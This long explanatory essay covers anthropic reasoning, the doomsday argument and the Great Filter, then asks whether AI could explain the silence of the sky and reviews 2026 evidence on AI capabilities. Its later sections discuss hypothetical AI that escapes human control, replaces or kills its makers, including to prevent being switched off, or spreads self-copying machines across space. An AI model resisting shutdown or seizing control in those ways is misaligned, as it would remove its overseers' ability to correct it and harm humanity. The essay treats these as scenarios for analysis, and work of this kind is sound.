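Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for possible worlds with many observers, so you should give a world more weight the more observers it contains.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, unable to see the others, and then learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

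On the self-sampling assumption, you should start by treating heads and tails as equally likely, because the coin was fair. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if it landed heads, but had only a one in 100 chance of being there if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

On the self-indication assumption, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by 100 to one, which brings you back to even odds.

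| Assumption | Chance of heads before you see the room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 50% | 99% |
| Self-indication | 1% | 50% |

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument in the early 1980s, according to *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*. The philosopher John Leslie later published it, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at his own version. The argument treats all humans, past and future, like the people in the numbered rooms.

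About 60 billion people have lived so far, so your birth rank, meaning your place in the order of all human births, is about 60 billion. Suppose, as Olum does, that there are only two possible futures. Either humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion births, or it lasts much longer and reaches 200 trillion. If you are a random human, your chance of having exactly your birth rank is one in 200 billion in the short future and one in 200 trillion in the long one. Your rank therefore favours the short future by 1,000 to one. If you gave the short future a probability *P(S)* beforehand and the long one *P(L)*, the probability of the short future is now

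$$P(S \mid \text{your rank}) = \frac{P(S)}{P(S) + P(L)/1000}$$

Someone who first put the chance of an early end at 10 per cent should raise it to 99 per cent, and someone who started at 1 per cent should raise it to 91 per cent.

Gott used time instead of births. If we observe something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. He took our species to be 200,000 years old, which gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

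Olum objects that Gott at first ignored both what we already know about how long such things last and the fact that we are more likely to observe long-lived things. He checked the rule against Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. The rule gives a show that has just opened a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 days, but only 78 per cent of the shows closed that soon. He adds that the age of our species has little to do with many of the ways it might end. The danger is that we can now destroy ourselves and lack good safeguards, however long it took us to reach this point.

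### How self-indication cancels the argument

The long future contains 1,000 times as many people as the short one. On the self-indication assumption, your existence therefore favours it by 1,000 to one, which exactly offsets the evidence from your birth rank. In general, if a future *a* contains *N<sub>a</sub>* people,

$$P(a \mid \text{your rank}) \propto \frac{1}{N_a} \times N_a \times P(a) = P(a)$$

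Both futures contain exactly one person with your birth rank, so learning that you are that person does not help you choose between them. You still give each future the probability you gave it before, from studying the actual dangers.

Olum defends the assumption by replacing God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. She tosses a coin and picks 10 volunteers at random if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. If she picks you, everyone would agree that tails is more likely, since it gave you a better chance of being picked. Self-sampling would be correct if she had promised to include you whatever happened. But she could not promise this to everyone, whereas all the people God creates are in the same position. Olum concludes that our case is like the random selection, because nothing guaranteed that any of us would exist.

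He also describes a strange consequence of the doomsday argument. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. People resolve that if it explodes, they will settle space and multiply the number of humans who ever live by 1,000. An explosion would then make us extraordinarily early humans, so self-sampling lowers its probability from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. The plan would work equally well if the star had already exploded but its light had not yet reached Earth. Nobody can influence a star by making a resolution, so there is strong reason to distrust the argument.

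In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) rejects the doomsday argument because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class, the group you imagine yourself drawn from. Olum gives an example in which a coin landing tails creates ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. A human in one of the first ten rooms must decide whether he could have been a chimpanzee, because heads is almost certain if he could and the odds are even if he couldn't.

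### Objections to self-indication

Self-indication has an equally strange consequence, which Bostrom called the presumptuous philosopher. In his thought experiment, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan an experiment to decide between the theories, but a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely to be true.

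Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally credible beforehand. But he suggests that a theory may deserve less credence the larger the universe it describes, which could cancel the effect. This makes the philosopher less absurd, but reducing a theory's credence in exact proportion to its observers also removes the correction that cancelled the doomsday argument. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds no compelling evidence for self-indication apart from its usefulness against that argument. However, *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the doomsday argument is presumptuous too, because it makes people extremely confident about a distant future they have never observed.

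*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a different rule. It multiplies the chance that somebody with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from all observers. Having more observers in the universe raises the first chance and lowers the second by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Under this rule, your existence shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer. It does not support the presumptuous philosopher's claim that a universe with more observers is more probable.

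But the doomsday argument still works under their rule. Your memories include your approximate birth rank, and a long future adds nobody else with that rank, so it only reduces the chance of picking you. They also argue that any reference class will do if it is large enough for the question. For example, you can apply the argument to *Homo sapiens* or to the whole genus *Homo*, but you will be estimating a different total in each case. This answers part of Neal's complaint, but it doesn't address the exploding star.

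### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

In 2010 Katja Grace, then a student of anthropic reasoning, argued that self-indication gives us a different reason to expect doom. Her model has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. There are three possible worlds, which differ only in where the Great Filter lies. In each, exactly one planet gets past the filter and reaches the last stage.

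| Position of the filter | Planets that reach stage 1 | Stage 2 (ours) | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Grace began by treating the three worlds as equally likely. Self-indication changes their odds to 3 : 5 : 7, in proportion to their totals. We then multiply each world's odds by the share of its total that is at stage 2, as we are. Those shares are one in three, one in five and three in seven, so the odds become 1 : 1 : 3. The probability that we live in the third world, whose filter lies ahead of us, has therefore risen from 33 per cent to 60.

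The effect would be very large in a real galaxy. Suppose a million planets reach our stage if the filter is ahead of them, but only one does if the filter is behind. Our existence then favours the first possibility by a million to one. Self-indication has no such effect on the doomsday argument, because both futures contain one person in your position.

Critics can question the equal starting odds. Hanson noted that many biologists, including Mayr, expect a large filter in our past. But someone who began 99 per cent sure that the filter was behind us would still end with odds of about 10,000 to one that it was ahead. To resist the conclusion, one would have to begin with odds of about a million to one against a filter ahead, which is a lot of confidence even though few dangers seem likely to stop almost every civilisation.

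A better objection is that self-indication favours every hypothesis on which many civilisations reach our stage, whatever happens to them next. If a million civilisations survive but stay at home, or spread in ways we can't see, the number that reached our stage is the same as if all million had destroyed themselves. The argument therefore supports a crowded Galaxy much more directly than it supports extinction. It would also undo much of the reassurance that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew from our ignorance about the origin of life, because it gives most weight to hypotheses on which life begins easily.

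### What a search of other galaxies could tell us

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of the whole Universe. A fraction *q* of civilisations at our stage go on to spread from galaxy to galaxy at a speed *v*. Nobody knows how often civilisations arise, so they treat every power of ten over a very wide range as equally plausible. Self-indication then changes any earlier estimates of *q* and *v* as follows, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one:

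$$P(q) \to \frac{P(q)}{q} \qquad\qquad P(v) \to \frac{P(v)}{v^3}$$

Suppose you think it equally likely that one civilisation in two will expand and that one in 200 will. If fewer civilisations expand, many more can arise before the Universe fills up, so there are more observers in our position. Taking our existence into account therefore makes the lower figure 100 times as likely as the higher.

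The effect on speed is even stronger, because the volume a civilisation fills grows with the cube of its speed. Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one implying a top speed of about a tenth of the speed of light and the other about nine tenths. Under self-indication, that person should be 99.9 per cent sure of the slower speed.

Astronomers could then look for expanding civilisations in other galaxies. If a perfect search found none, our estimate of *v* would return to where it began, because slow expansion would have left many civilisations visible. If a search able to detect only half of them found none, the 99.9 per cent would still fall to about 63. Neither result would change the estimate of *q*. A search counts only the civilisations that expand, so it cannot distinguish a universe where many arise and few succeed from one where few arise and most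 succeed.

The low *q* need not mean extinction, since civilisations might choose not to expand. Olson and Ord reply that if *q* is the product of several independent chances, such as the chance of surviving and the chance of then expanding, self-indication lowers the estimate of each one. This reasoning applies only to risks that every civilisation faces. If humanity began to expand between galaxies, the estimate of *q* would rise again, but the warning would by then be useless.

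They suggest an earlier test. Breakthrough Starshot was designed to send a tiny spacecraft to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light. If self-indication is right, such projects should run into unexpected difficulties. If much higher speeds prove practical, something is wrong with the assumption or the model, and the pessimism about survival loses its support. The test is real in principle but weak for now, because ambitious space projects often run into difficulties for ordinary reasons, and the prediction is about the highest practical speed for any advanced civilisation.

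### A universe already half full

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use a similar picture to explain why we exist so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If advanced life must pass several hard steps to evolve, it is much more likely to appear on long-lived planets. With six steps, the chance grows with the sixth power of the time available, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

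One proposed explanation for our early arrival is that civilisations like ours can arise only before "grabby" civilisations fill the Universe. Grabby civilisations would expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control and prevent newcomers from arising there.

The model needs three inputs:

- *How quickly the chance of a new civilisation rises with time.* The number of hard steps in the Earth's history suggests a power of about six, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.
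- *How often grabby civilisations arise.* Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as typical of the dates at which they begin.
- *How fast they expand.* We see no altered regions in the sky, which suggests more than half the speed of light. At such speeds, most civilisations close enough for us to see would already have arrived.

Given these inputs, grabby civilisations control 40 to 50 per cent of the Universe today. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one between 200 million and 2 billion years from now.

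The model's implications for our survival depend on *R*, the ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones. A civilisation at our stage has a 1/*R* chance of becoming grabby. *R* would have to exceed about 10,000 for even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our Galaxy, and ten million for one to be active there now, if each lasts a million years. Anyone who expects radio astronomers to find neighbours should therefore expect very few civilisations to expand, and ours probably not to be one of them. The self-indication assumption favours larger values of *R* in proportion to their size, so someone who initially thinks 10 and 10,000 equally likely should become 99.9 per cent sure of 10,000.

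Much of the published criticism concerns hard steps. Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred, but three years later Mills and colleagues questioned that idea. Kipping considers the model weaker because it depends on hard steps. Watson's revised estimate of between two and three steps is also below the three to nine that Hanson and colleagues took from earlier work.

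Another weak point is visibility, because the quiet machines that Ivliev describes could spread without a frontier that we would notice. Hanson and colleagues concede that the changes might be subtle, in which case we could not infer the speed of expansion and astronomers should look for long circular arcs. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) objects that the model is in tension with the principle that the Universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, though it notes that searches of distant galaxies could test the idea.

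The puzzle the model is meant to solve also depends on how we reason from our own existence. We seem surprisingly early only if we treat ourselves as a random pick from all civilisations that will ever arise. Under the self-indication assumption, later civilisations make no difference, for the same reason that later humans make no difference to the doomsday argument. Our early arrival then needs no deadline to explain it, although grabby civilisations might still exist.

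Kipping's simpler model gives a similar result when he adds self-indication. If more civilisations launch self-spreading machines, more observers arise, but the machines leave less room for them. The number of observers is greatest when the machines have filled about 63 per cent of the Universe. This result assumes that observers and launches become more common in the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

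### How much depends on the assumption

Grace's model shows how far the choice of assumption can change the answer. On the self-sampling assumption, what counts is the share of observers who are at our stage, which is one in three, one in five and three in seven in her three worlds. If every planet at every stage has the same number of observers, the probabilities of a filter ahead are:

| Assumption | With three planets | With a million planets |
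|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 45% | 60% |
| Self-indication | 60% | 99.9998% |

Self-sampling looks much less alarming here, but only because the populations are equal. If the one civilisation that reaches the last stage has far more people than all the others combined, the total is nearly the same in every world. Self-sampling then favours a filter ahead almost as strongly as self-indication does. It would even more strongly favour a world where nobody reached the last stage, which is the doomsday argument applied to a whole galaxy. Counting only observers at our own stage avoids both results, because all of them see what we see in every world. The probability then stays at 33 per cent, but nobody has a good independent reason for choosing such a narrow class.

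There may be no correct rule for this kind of reasoning. *Against Self-Location* (2024) questions whether reason requires any particular probabilities about which observer one is. On that view, we can be certain that our universe permits observers, but our existence may not determine how we should divide our belief among the possible universes that do. Kipping also notes that there is no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning.

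The same facts can thus leave the estimated risk of extinction unchanged or make extinction seem almost certain, depending on a rule that no observation has yet confirmed. Self-indication seems better supported than self-sampling, because it treats everyone alike and doesn't imply that anyone can influence the stars. But it supports only the conclusion that many civilisations reach our stage and few visibly expand. Concluding that they destroy themselves would require evidence of a cause.

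## Whether AI could explain the silence

AI is an obvious candidate for ending many civilisations, because any species that invents computers might build it. Garrett's 2024 paper explains fairly well why AI might arrive before a civilisation has spread beyond its home planet, but not why the AI would then disappear along with its makers. An AI that outlived them could settle the Galaxy in their place.

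### A race between AI and settlement

Garrett assumes that technological civilisations arise elsewhere in the Galaxy and that each develops AI early on. He then argues as follows:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within a few decades, and less capable AI could start a disastrous war before then.
2. A species living on several planets could survive such a disaster, because the other settlements would carry on and learn from it.
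3. Settlements that can support themselves take many decades to build, and possibly centuries.
4. AI therefore ends almost every civilisation while it still lives on one planet, after it has been detectable for only 100 to 200 years.

Garrett expects civilizations everywhere to develop advanced AI before they can settle other planets. AI depends mostly on data and computing power, and AI systems can help improve themselves. Space travel has to overcome limits on energy and materials, and settlers also have to stay healthy and govern themselves far from home. Garrett considers whether biological beings might survive by merging with AI, but he thinks a superintelligence would gain little from merging with slow, fragile bodies. He wants governments to regulate AI worldwide, though he expects this to be very difficult, if not impossible.

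The second step is doubtful. Settling several planets would protect people from war much better than from a superintelligence, which could send copies of itself to the settlements by radio. Garrett suggests using distant outposts to test AI in isolation. But he also expects AI to be a key tool for reaching other planets, so settlers would probably bring it with them.

Even if an AI disaster usually comes before settlement, some civilisations should settle other planets first. Suppose a disaster takes 100 years on average and settlement takes 1,000, each with a constant chance per year. Settlement then comes first in one case out of eleven. At Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, about 100 million have arisen in the past 10 billion years, so about 9 million would have settled other planets in time. For that number to fall below one, settlement would have to take more than 10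 billion years on average. This calculation overestimates the number of early settlers, because no civilisation can settle a planet in the first few years after inventing radio. But the estimate would have to be millions of times too high for AI disasters to explain the silence.

### What the short lifetime is based on

Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century is the product of two numbers. The three astronomical factors of the Drake equation multiply to about 0.1, which is fairly well established. For the product of the next three, which cover the origin of life, intelligence and technology, he also uses 0.1, an optimistic value, although nobody knows the true one. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 civilisations a year, so *N* ≈ 0.01*L*.

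The table compares his result with what one gets from a much lower value for the last three factors.

| Average lifetime, *L* | *N* if the last three factors multiply to 0.1 | *N* if they multiply to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 0.00000001 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion years | 10 million | 0.1 |

The results of radio searches are consistent with most of this table. The searches have covered so little that they cannot rule out 10,000 civilisations, so even with Garrett's factors *L* could be a million years. With the lower value, the Galaxy would usually contain no other civilisation even if each lasted a billion years. Garrett explains that a search would probably miss a handful of civilisations because the large telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time. He claims only that his estimate of *L* is consistent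 with the searches. He inferred it from the race between AI and settlement, and the only evidence about that race comes from the Earth, where it is still under way.

The lack of settlers is much harder to explain than the lack of radio signals. Garrett treats the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further support for his view, but his explanation does not easily account for it.

### Why replacement does not empty the sky

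The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out the difficulty more than a decade earlier. He warned that some disaster may lie ahead of us, but added in brackets that it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops this remark into an argument. An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would itself have passed the filter. If many civilisations had built such AIs before us, we would see the results in the sky, or the machines would already have reached Earth and we wouldn't be here.

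Garrett's paper contains most of the premises for this objection. He finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers' support. He describes machine civilisations as especially well adapted to space, and notes that many people expect any extraterrestrials we meet to be machines. Yet he concludes that AI may end both the biological civilisation and the machine one. The only event he describes that would end both is a war fought before superintelligence exists.

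The objection also affects how we judge our own future, because it makes evidence for one pessimistic belief count against another. Suppose civilisations are equally likely to be rare or common, and the main danger to them is equally likely to be an AI that spreads or something that leaves only silence. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25 per cent. The silence rules out common civilisations combined with spreading AI, so each of the other three rises to 33 per cent. The probability that AI is the main danger falls from 50 per cent to 33. It would fall to zero if we then learned that civilisations are common, and return to 50 if we learned that they are rare.

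So the silence reassures us about AI only to the extent that we think others have been in our position. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* allows that perhaps only one planet in 10<sup>100</sup> produces intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving AI. In that case nobody close enough for us to see has ever faced the danger, and the silence is not evidence about it. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a forum post, depends much more on others having preceded us. It argues that, unless we are unique, something must limit the growth of civilisations. That could be self-annihilation, but not indifferent machines that consume resources without limit, so the post concludes that the usual fear about AI is misplaced. But "unless we are unique" is a large exception, since Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at about one in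 two even before considering the silence.

Stuart Armstrong made the argument in a few sentences in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* (2014). AI could easily colonise the Universe, so the filter must come before anyone builds AI. If AI is easy to build, we may be about to build it, which means the filter is already behind us. If the filter is still ahead of us, AI must be hard to build.

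Readers of the post suggested other explanations. One was that species die just before they build AI. The objection was that different civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, so a dangerous technology would destroy nearly all of them only if it came directly before superintelligence. The military AI in Garrett's war scenario might be such a technology. Another reader questioned how sure we can be that colonisation is easy. If the silence already means that something surprising is true, the surprise might be that machines cannot survive the journey between stars.

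### Grace's conclusion about AI

Katja Grace's three-planet model suggested that the filter is ahead of us. In *SIA says AI is no big threat* (SIA is the self-indication assumption), she also argued that the silence counts against an "AI explosion", in which an AI escapes human control and reshapes as much of the Universe as it can reach. If we are about to cause such an explosion, nobody who could have reached us has caused one before, and the whole filter is behind us. But the silence gives us reason to suspect that at least part of the filter is still ahead.

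Self-indication makes this effect much stronger, because an AI explosion allows only one civilisation in our position, while a quiet danger might allow a million. With those numbers, someone who was 90 per cent sure of an AI explosion would have to lower that probability to about one in 110,000.

Grace found that, under the self-sampling assumption, whether we should expect an AI explosion depends on whether AIs count as observers. If they do, an explosion would probably create so many of them that we would be extraordinarily early among observers, so we should not expect one. If they don't, an explosion would mean few observers come after us, which the doomsday argument favours.

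The title of Grace's post overstates her argument. The argument makes AI less frightening only by making some other end more likely. It also applies only to an AI that expands on a huge scale. An AI that killed everyone and remained on Earth would leave room for a million civilisations at our stage, so self-indication would favour it as strongly as it favours a deadly virus.

The visibility objection also weakens if machines travel very fast. Machines sent by an AI from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about 25,000 years after the first light showing their departure. Few such expansions would be visible at any moment, and nobody would be left to observe those that had already arrived. Machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would give far more warning, arriving more than 22 million years after the first sign of them.

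### AI that leaves no successor

To explain the silence by AI, one needs machines that stop, stay at home or escape our notice.

The war Garrett describes could stop the machines only if it came before they could run their own power stations and factories. Even then, a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whose descendants could rebuild and eventually develop AI again.

Dougan argues that low fertility could end a civilization without a war. Fertility worldwide fell from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extends the trend to a long-term level of 1.35. In his model, the human population then falls to 10 million by about 2550 and to 10,000 by about 3000. If fertility fell to 0.6, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434. He expects the same decline in any species that has no predators, saves most of its infants,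 invents contraception and lives comfortably.

The forecast uses a single average for all of humanity, although some communities have much larger families than others. If one person in a thousand belonged to communities that kept growing by 1 per cent a year, these 8 million people would have more than a billion descendants after 500 years. That would require enough of their children to keep having large families, which is far from certain. But Dougan's model can explain the silence only if practically no planet has such communities.

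His claim that machines stop when their makers die out is no stronger. He bases it on the idea that machines never become conscious, which he infers from the silence. But a machine does not need consciousness to mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself, just as a bacterium does not need it to divide. Under his slower forecast, people would have about a thousand years to launch one such machine before they died out.

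### AI that sees no reason to expand

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that AI might keep civilisations at home without killing anyone. In Ivliev's summary of the argument, civilisations hand more and more decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage. If the main motives for spreading across the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will not share them, and the expansion never happens. A reader of Armstrong's post similarly observed that modern builders could easily outdo the pyramids of ancient Egypt, but no ruler in the past century has had a comparable tomb.

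Ivliev agrees that AI might reject such motives but thinks it would have better ones. A civilisation could send small probes to nearby stars to study their planets and to store its knowledge, and perhaps its genetic material, in case of disaster at home. He calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 45 trillion joules. That is roughly what humanity now uses in two seconds. He states the condition for sending backups as

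$$pV > c$$

where *p* is the chance per billion years that a disaster in one place wipes out a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value it puts on its survival and its knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. Since *c* is tiny, he concludes that almost any civilisation that cares about its future should send some.

The formula compares a value with a share of energy, so one cannot simply put numbers into it. It also leaves out the chance, *q*, that a backup works and the expected harm, *R*, that the probes might do, for example by copying themselves without limit or becoming rivals. A fuller condition would be

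$$pqV > c + R$$

A cautious AI might decide that *R* is too large, no matter how few resources the probes take. In reply, Ivliev proposes slow, limited copying with regular checks. That would reduce the risk, but checking on a machine is hard when exchanging messages with it takes decades.

Ivliev's better argument against Popov is that Popov's explanation requires every civilisation to make the same decision. Civilisations with different histories would presumably give their AIs different goals, and a single AI that valued backups could seed a large region of space over millions of years.

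The refusal would also have to be permanent. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, notes that more than 10<sup>20</sup> stars have produced no civilisation that visibly colonised space. If even a tenth of the filter that prevented this, or two of its 20 powers of ten, is still ahead of us, our chance of starting such a colonisation is below 1 per cent. He suggests that we might never start one because we always try to prevent it and always succeed.

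Popov's AI is especially hard to reconcile with one that exterminates its makers. The usual reason for expecting an AI to harm people is Omohundro's argument that more resources help with almost any goal, and an AI with that motive would seek the resources of other planets too. An AI that was content with what it had might still kill its makers to stop them from switching it off, but that much concern about threats would also give it a reason to watch for rivals around other stars. An AI could conceivably kill everyone on a planet and still be too incurious to leave, but replacement would explain the silence only if nearly every AI that exterminated its makers were like that.

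### Quiet expansion

Machines might also spread without our noticing. Ivliev thinks this would become possible once AI could build, repair and extend industry in space with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this. A civilisation at that stage could send one probe a year for 10,000 years, one for each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there might be between a million and a billion of them after a few million years. They would use little power, spend most of their time dormant and seldom communicate.

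Universe Today says this explains why we see no giant structures, since successful civilisations would not build them. But Ivliev does not think the Galaxy is full of quiet machines. He argues that if an old civilisation had sent such probes, we should expect to find some in the Solar System or around nearby stars. We know of none, so he concludes that old, stable civilisations with this technology probably never arose within reach of us. His filter therefore acts slightly later than Garrett's, but before a civilisation can build industry in space. AI is only one of several dangers that might cause it.

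His own numbers weaken that conclusion. If a million probes were scattered evenly among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, only one star in 100,000 would have one, and there would probably be none within 100 light years of the Sun. With a billion probes, there would be about 100 within that distance, but only a 1% chance that one was in the Solar System. Astronomers have also hardly looked for objects this small. The lack of known probes is therefore only weak evidence that nobody sent any.

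Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests searching the Moon for signs of self-copying probes. Ellery expects traces of asteroid mining to be hard to tell from natural processes, and thinks the Moon would be a better base for such a probe. The probe could build nuclear reactors from lunar materials, and these reactors would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the ground. Finding such a site would show that somebody's machines had lasted long enough to cross interstellar space. We could conclude much less from not finding one, at least until people had searched a good part of the Moon.

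### Would machines destroy themselves?

AI could still explain the silence if machines replace their makers and then destroy themselves. Hawking thought that self-designing machines might be unstable but did not say why. Some threats to biological species would also threaten machines, but others might not.

Rivalry would probably persist among AIs. Copies of an AI at different stars would take years to exchange messages, so their plans could diverge until they were competing for the same resources. Ellery applies the prisoner's dilemma to civilisations that meet without knowing how the other will behave. Suppose that each gains 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gains 4 and its victim nothing. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. But Ellery expects such conflicts to leave the most advanced civilisation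 in control, so they would not explain the silence.

Accidents are a more plausible cause because machines built to one design can share a weakness, as Sotos pointed out. A million copies of one program might all fail in the same circumstances, or all install the same faulty update. The update would travel at the speed of light, reaching distant copies before any ship could bring a warning. Engineers can reduce this danger by testing each update in one place first, and a superintelligence would presumably think of that too.

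Dangerous inventions would threaten a machine civilisation too. It might make discoveries much faster than we do and therefore reach a disastrous one sooner. If a single AI made all the decisions, it would avoid the main danger in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, which is the few individuals who want to destroy everything, but it would still face experiments whose danger nobody can foresee. An AI that could rewrite its own goals might also choose one that it could satisfy by doing nothing, and then stop maintaining itself.

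Machines need not inherit the aggression that Hawking blamed for human violence, but they could evolve it. If they copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for materials, those that took more would leave more copies, as happens among animals. Ivliev cites a warning by Sagan and Newman that self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection. Even if machines did become aggressive, some would survive the resulting struggle.

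Machines may also last much longer than people, so they would face the long-term consequences of their choices. This should make them more careful, but it would not protect them from dangers they failed to foresee.

The greatest difference is that machines can leave their home planet relatively easily. To explain the silence, they would have to destroy themselves before leaving. Suppose a million machine civilisations each spend a century at home before their first copies leave. Each one's chance of destroying itself would have to be at least 13 per cent a year for fewer than one, on average, to survive that long. If they could leave after ten years, it would have to be about 75 per cent a year. An AI that unstable might well fail before it had finished replacing its makers, who could then try again.

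### Which outcomes fit the silence

| Outcome | Do the makers survive? | Is there a visible successor? | Does it fit the silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI starts a war before machines can maintain themselves | Probably some do | No | Only if the survivors almost never recover and spread |
| AI replaces its makers and expands openly | No | Yes | Only if civilisations are very rare, or the machines travel almost as fast as light |
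| AI replaces its makers and stays at home | No | No | Yes, if nearly every such AI does the same |
| The makers dwindle and their machines stop | No | No | Yes, if hardly any species launches self-copying machines first |
| AI persuades its makers not to expand | Yes | No | Yes, if the refusal is nearly universal and permanent |
| Machines expand quietly | Possibly | Not to present searches | Yes |
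| Machines replace their makers, then destroy themselves at home | No | No | Yes, if it happens quickly and almost every time |
| Machines spread to many stars, then destroy themselves | No | Perhaps ruins | Only if one fault reaches them all and we have overlooked the ruins |

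## What present AI systems and expert forecasts show

Hawking's warning about AI assumes that machines can match us, redesign themselves ever faster and develop goals that conflict with ours, and that we are too slow to keep up. He had little means of testing these premises. By late 2026 there was evidence on all of them, though much of it came from the companies that build the systems.

### Matching human intelligence

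METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best systems' time horizons have been doubling about every four months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that an Anthropic model had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks were too short to measure anything higher reliably.

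METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes models as strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding right answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

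Results from everyday research work are less impressive than METR's 16-hour figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that the company's coding agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of other models, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the software that runs finished models.

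Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The gap is large, since a system that completes 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks has a time horizon of a few hours at most. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement.

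The most striking claim is in mathematics. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one Riemann made.

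Hawking was probably right that machines can equal and exceed human thinking, at least where answers can be checked. They are weaker at judging which questions are worth asking, and that ability matters a good deal for whether they can redesign themselves.

### Automation and acceleration

Machines can do much of a company's research without its models improving faster every year. If automation raised the rate of improvement from 14 points a year to 28 on some scale, and the rate then stayed at 28, that would be a single jump. Hawking's premise requires the rate to keep rising, something like from 14 to 28 to 56.

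Automation may not speed up research much. METR's Thomas Kwa has argued that a huge increase in code need not bring a similar increase in the speed of research. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI reduces that half to nothing, they work only twice as fast, because the rest of their work takes as long as before. A reader of Kwa's post reported the same effect on his own team, which could test product ideas more quickly but found good ones about as often as before.

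In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by its own models. But the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

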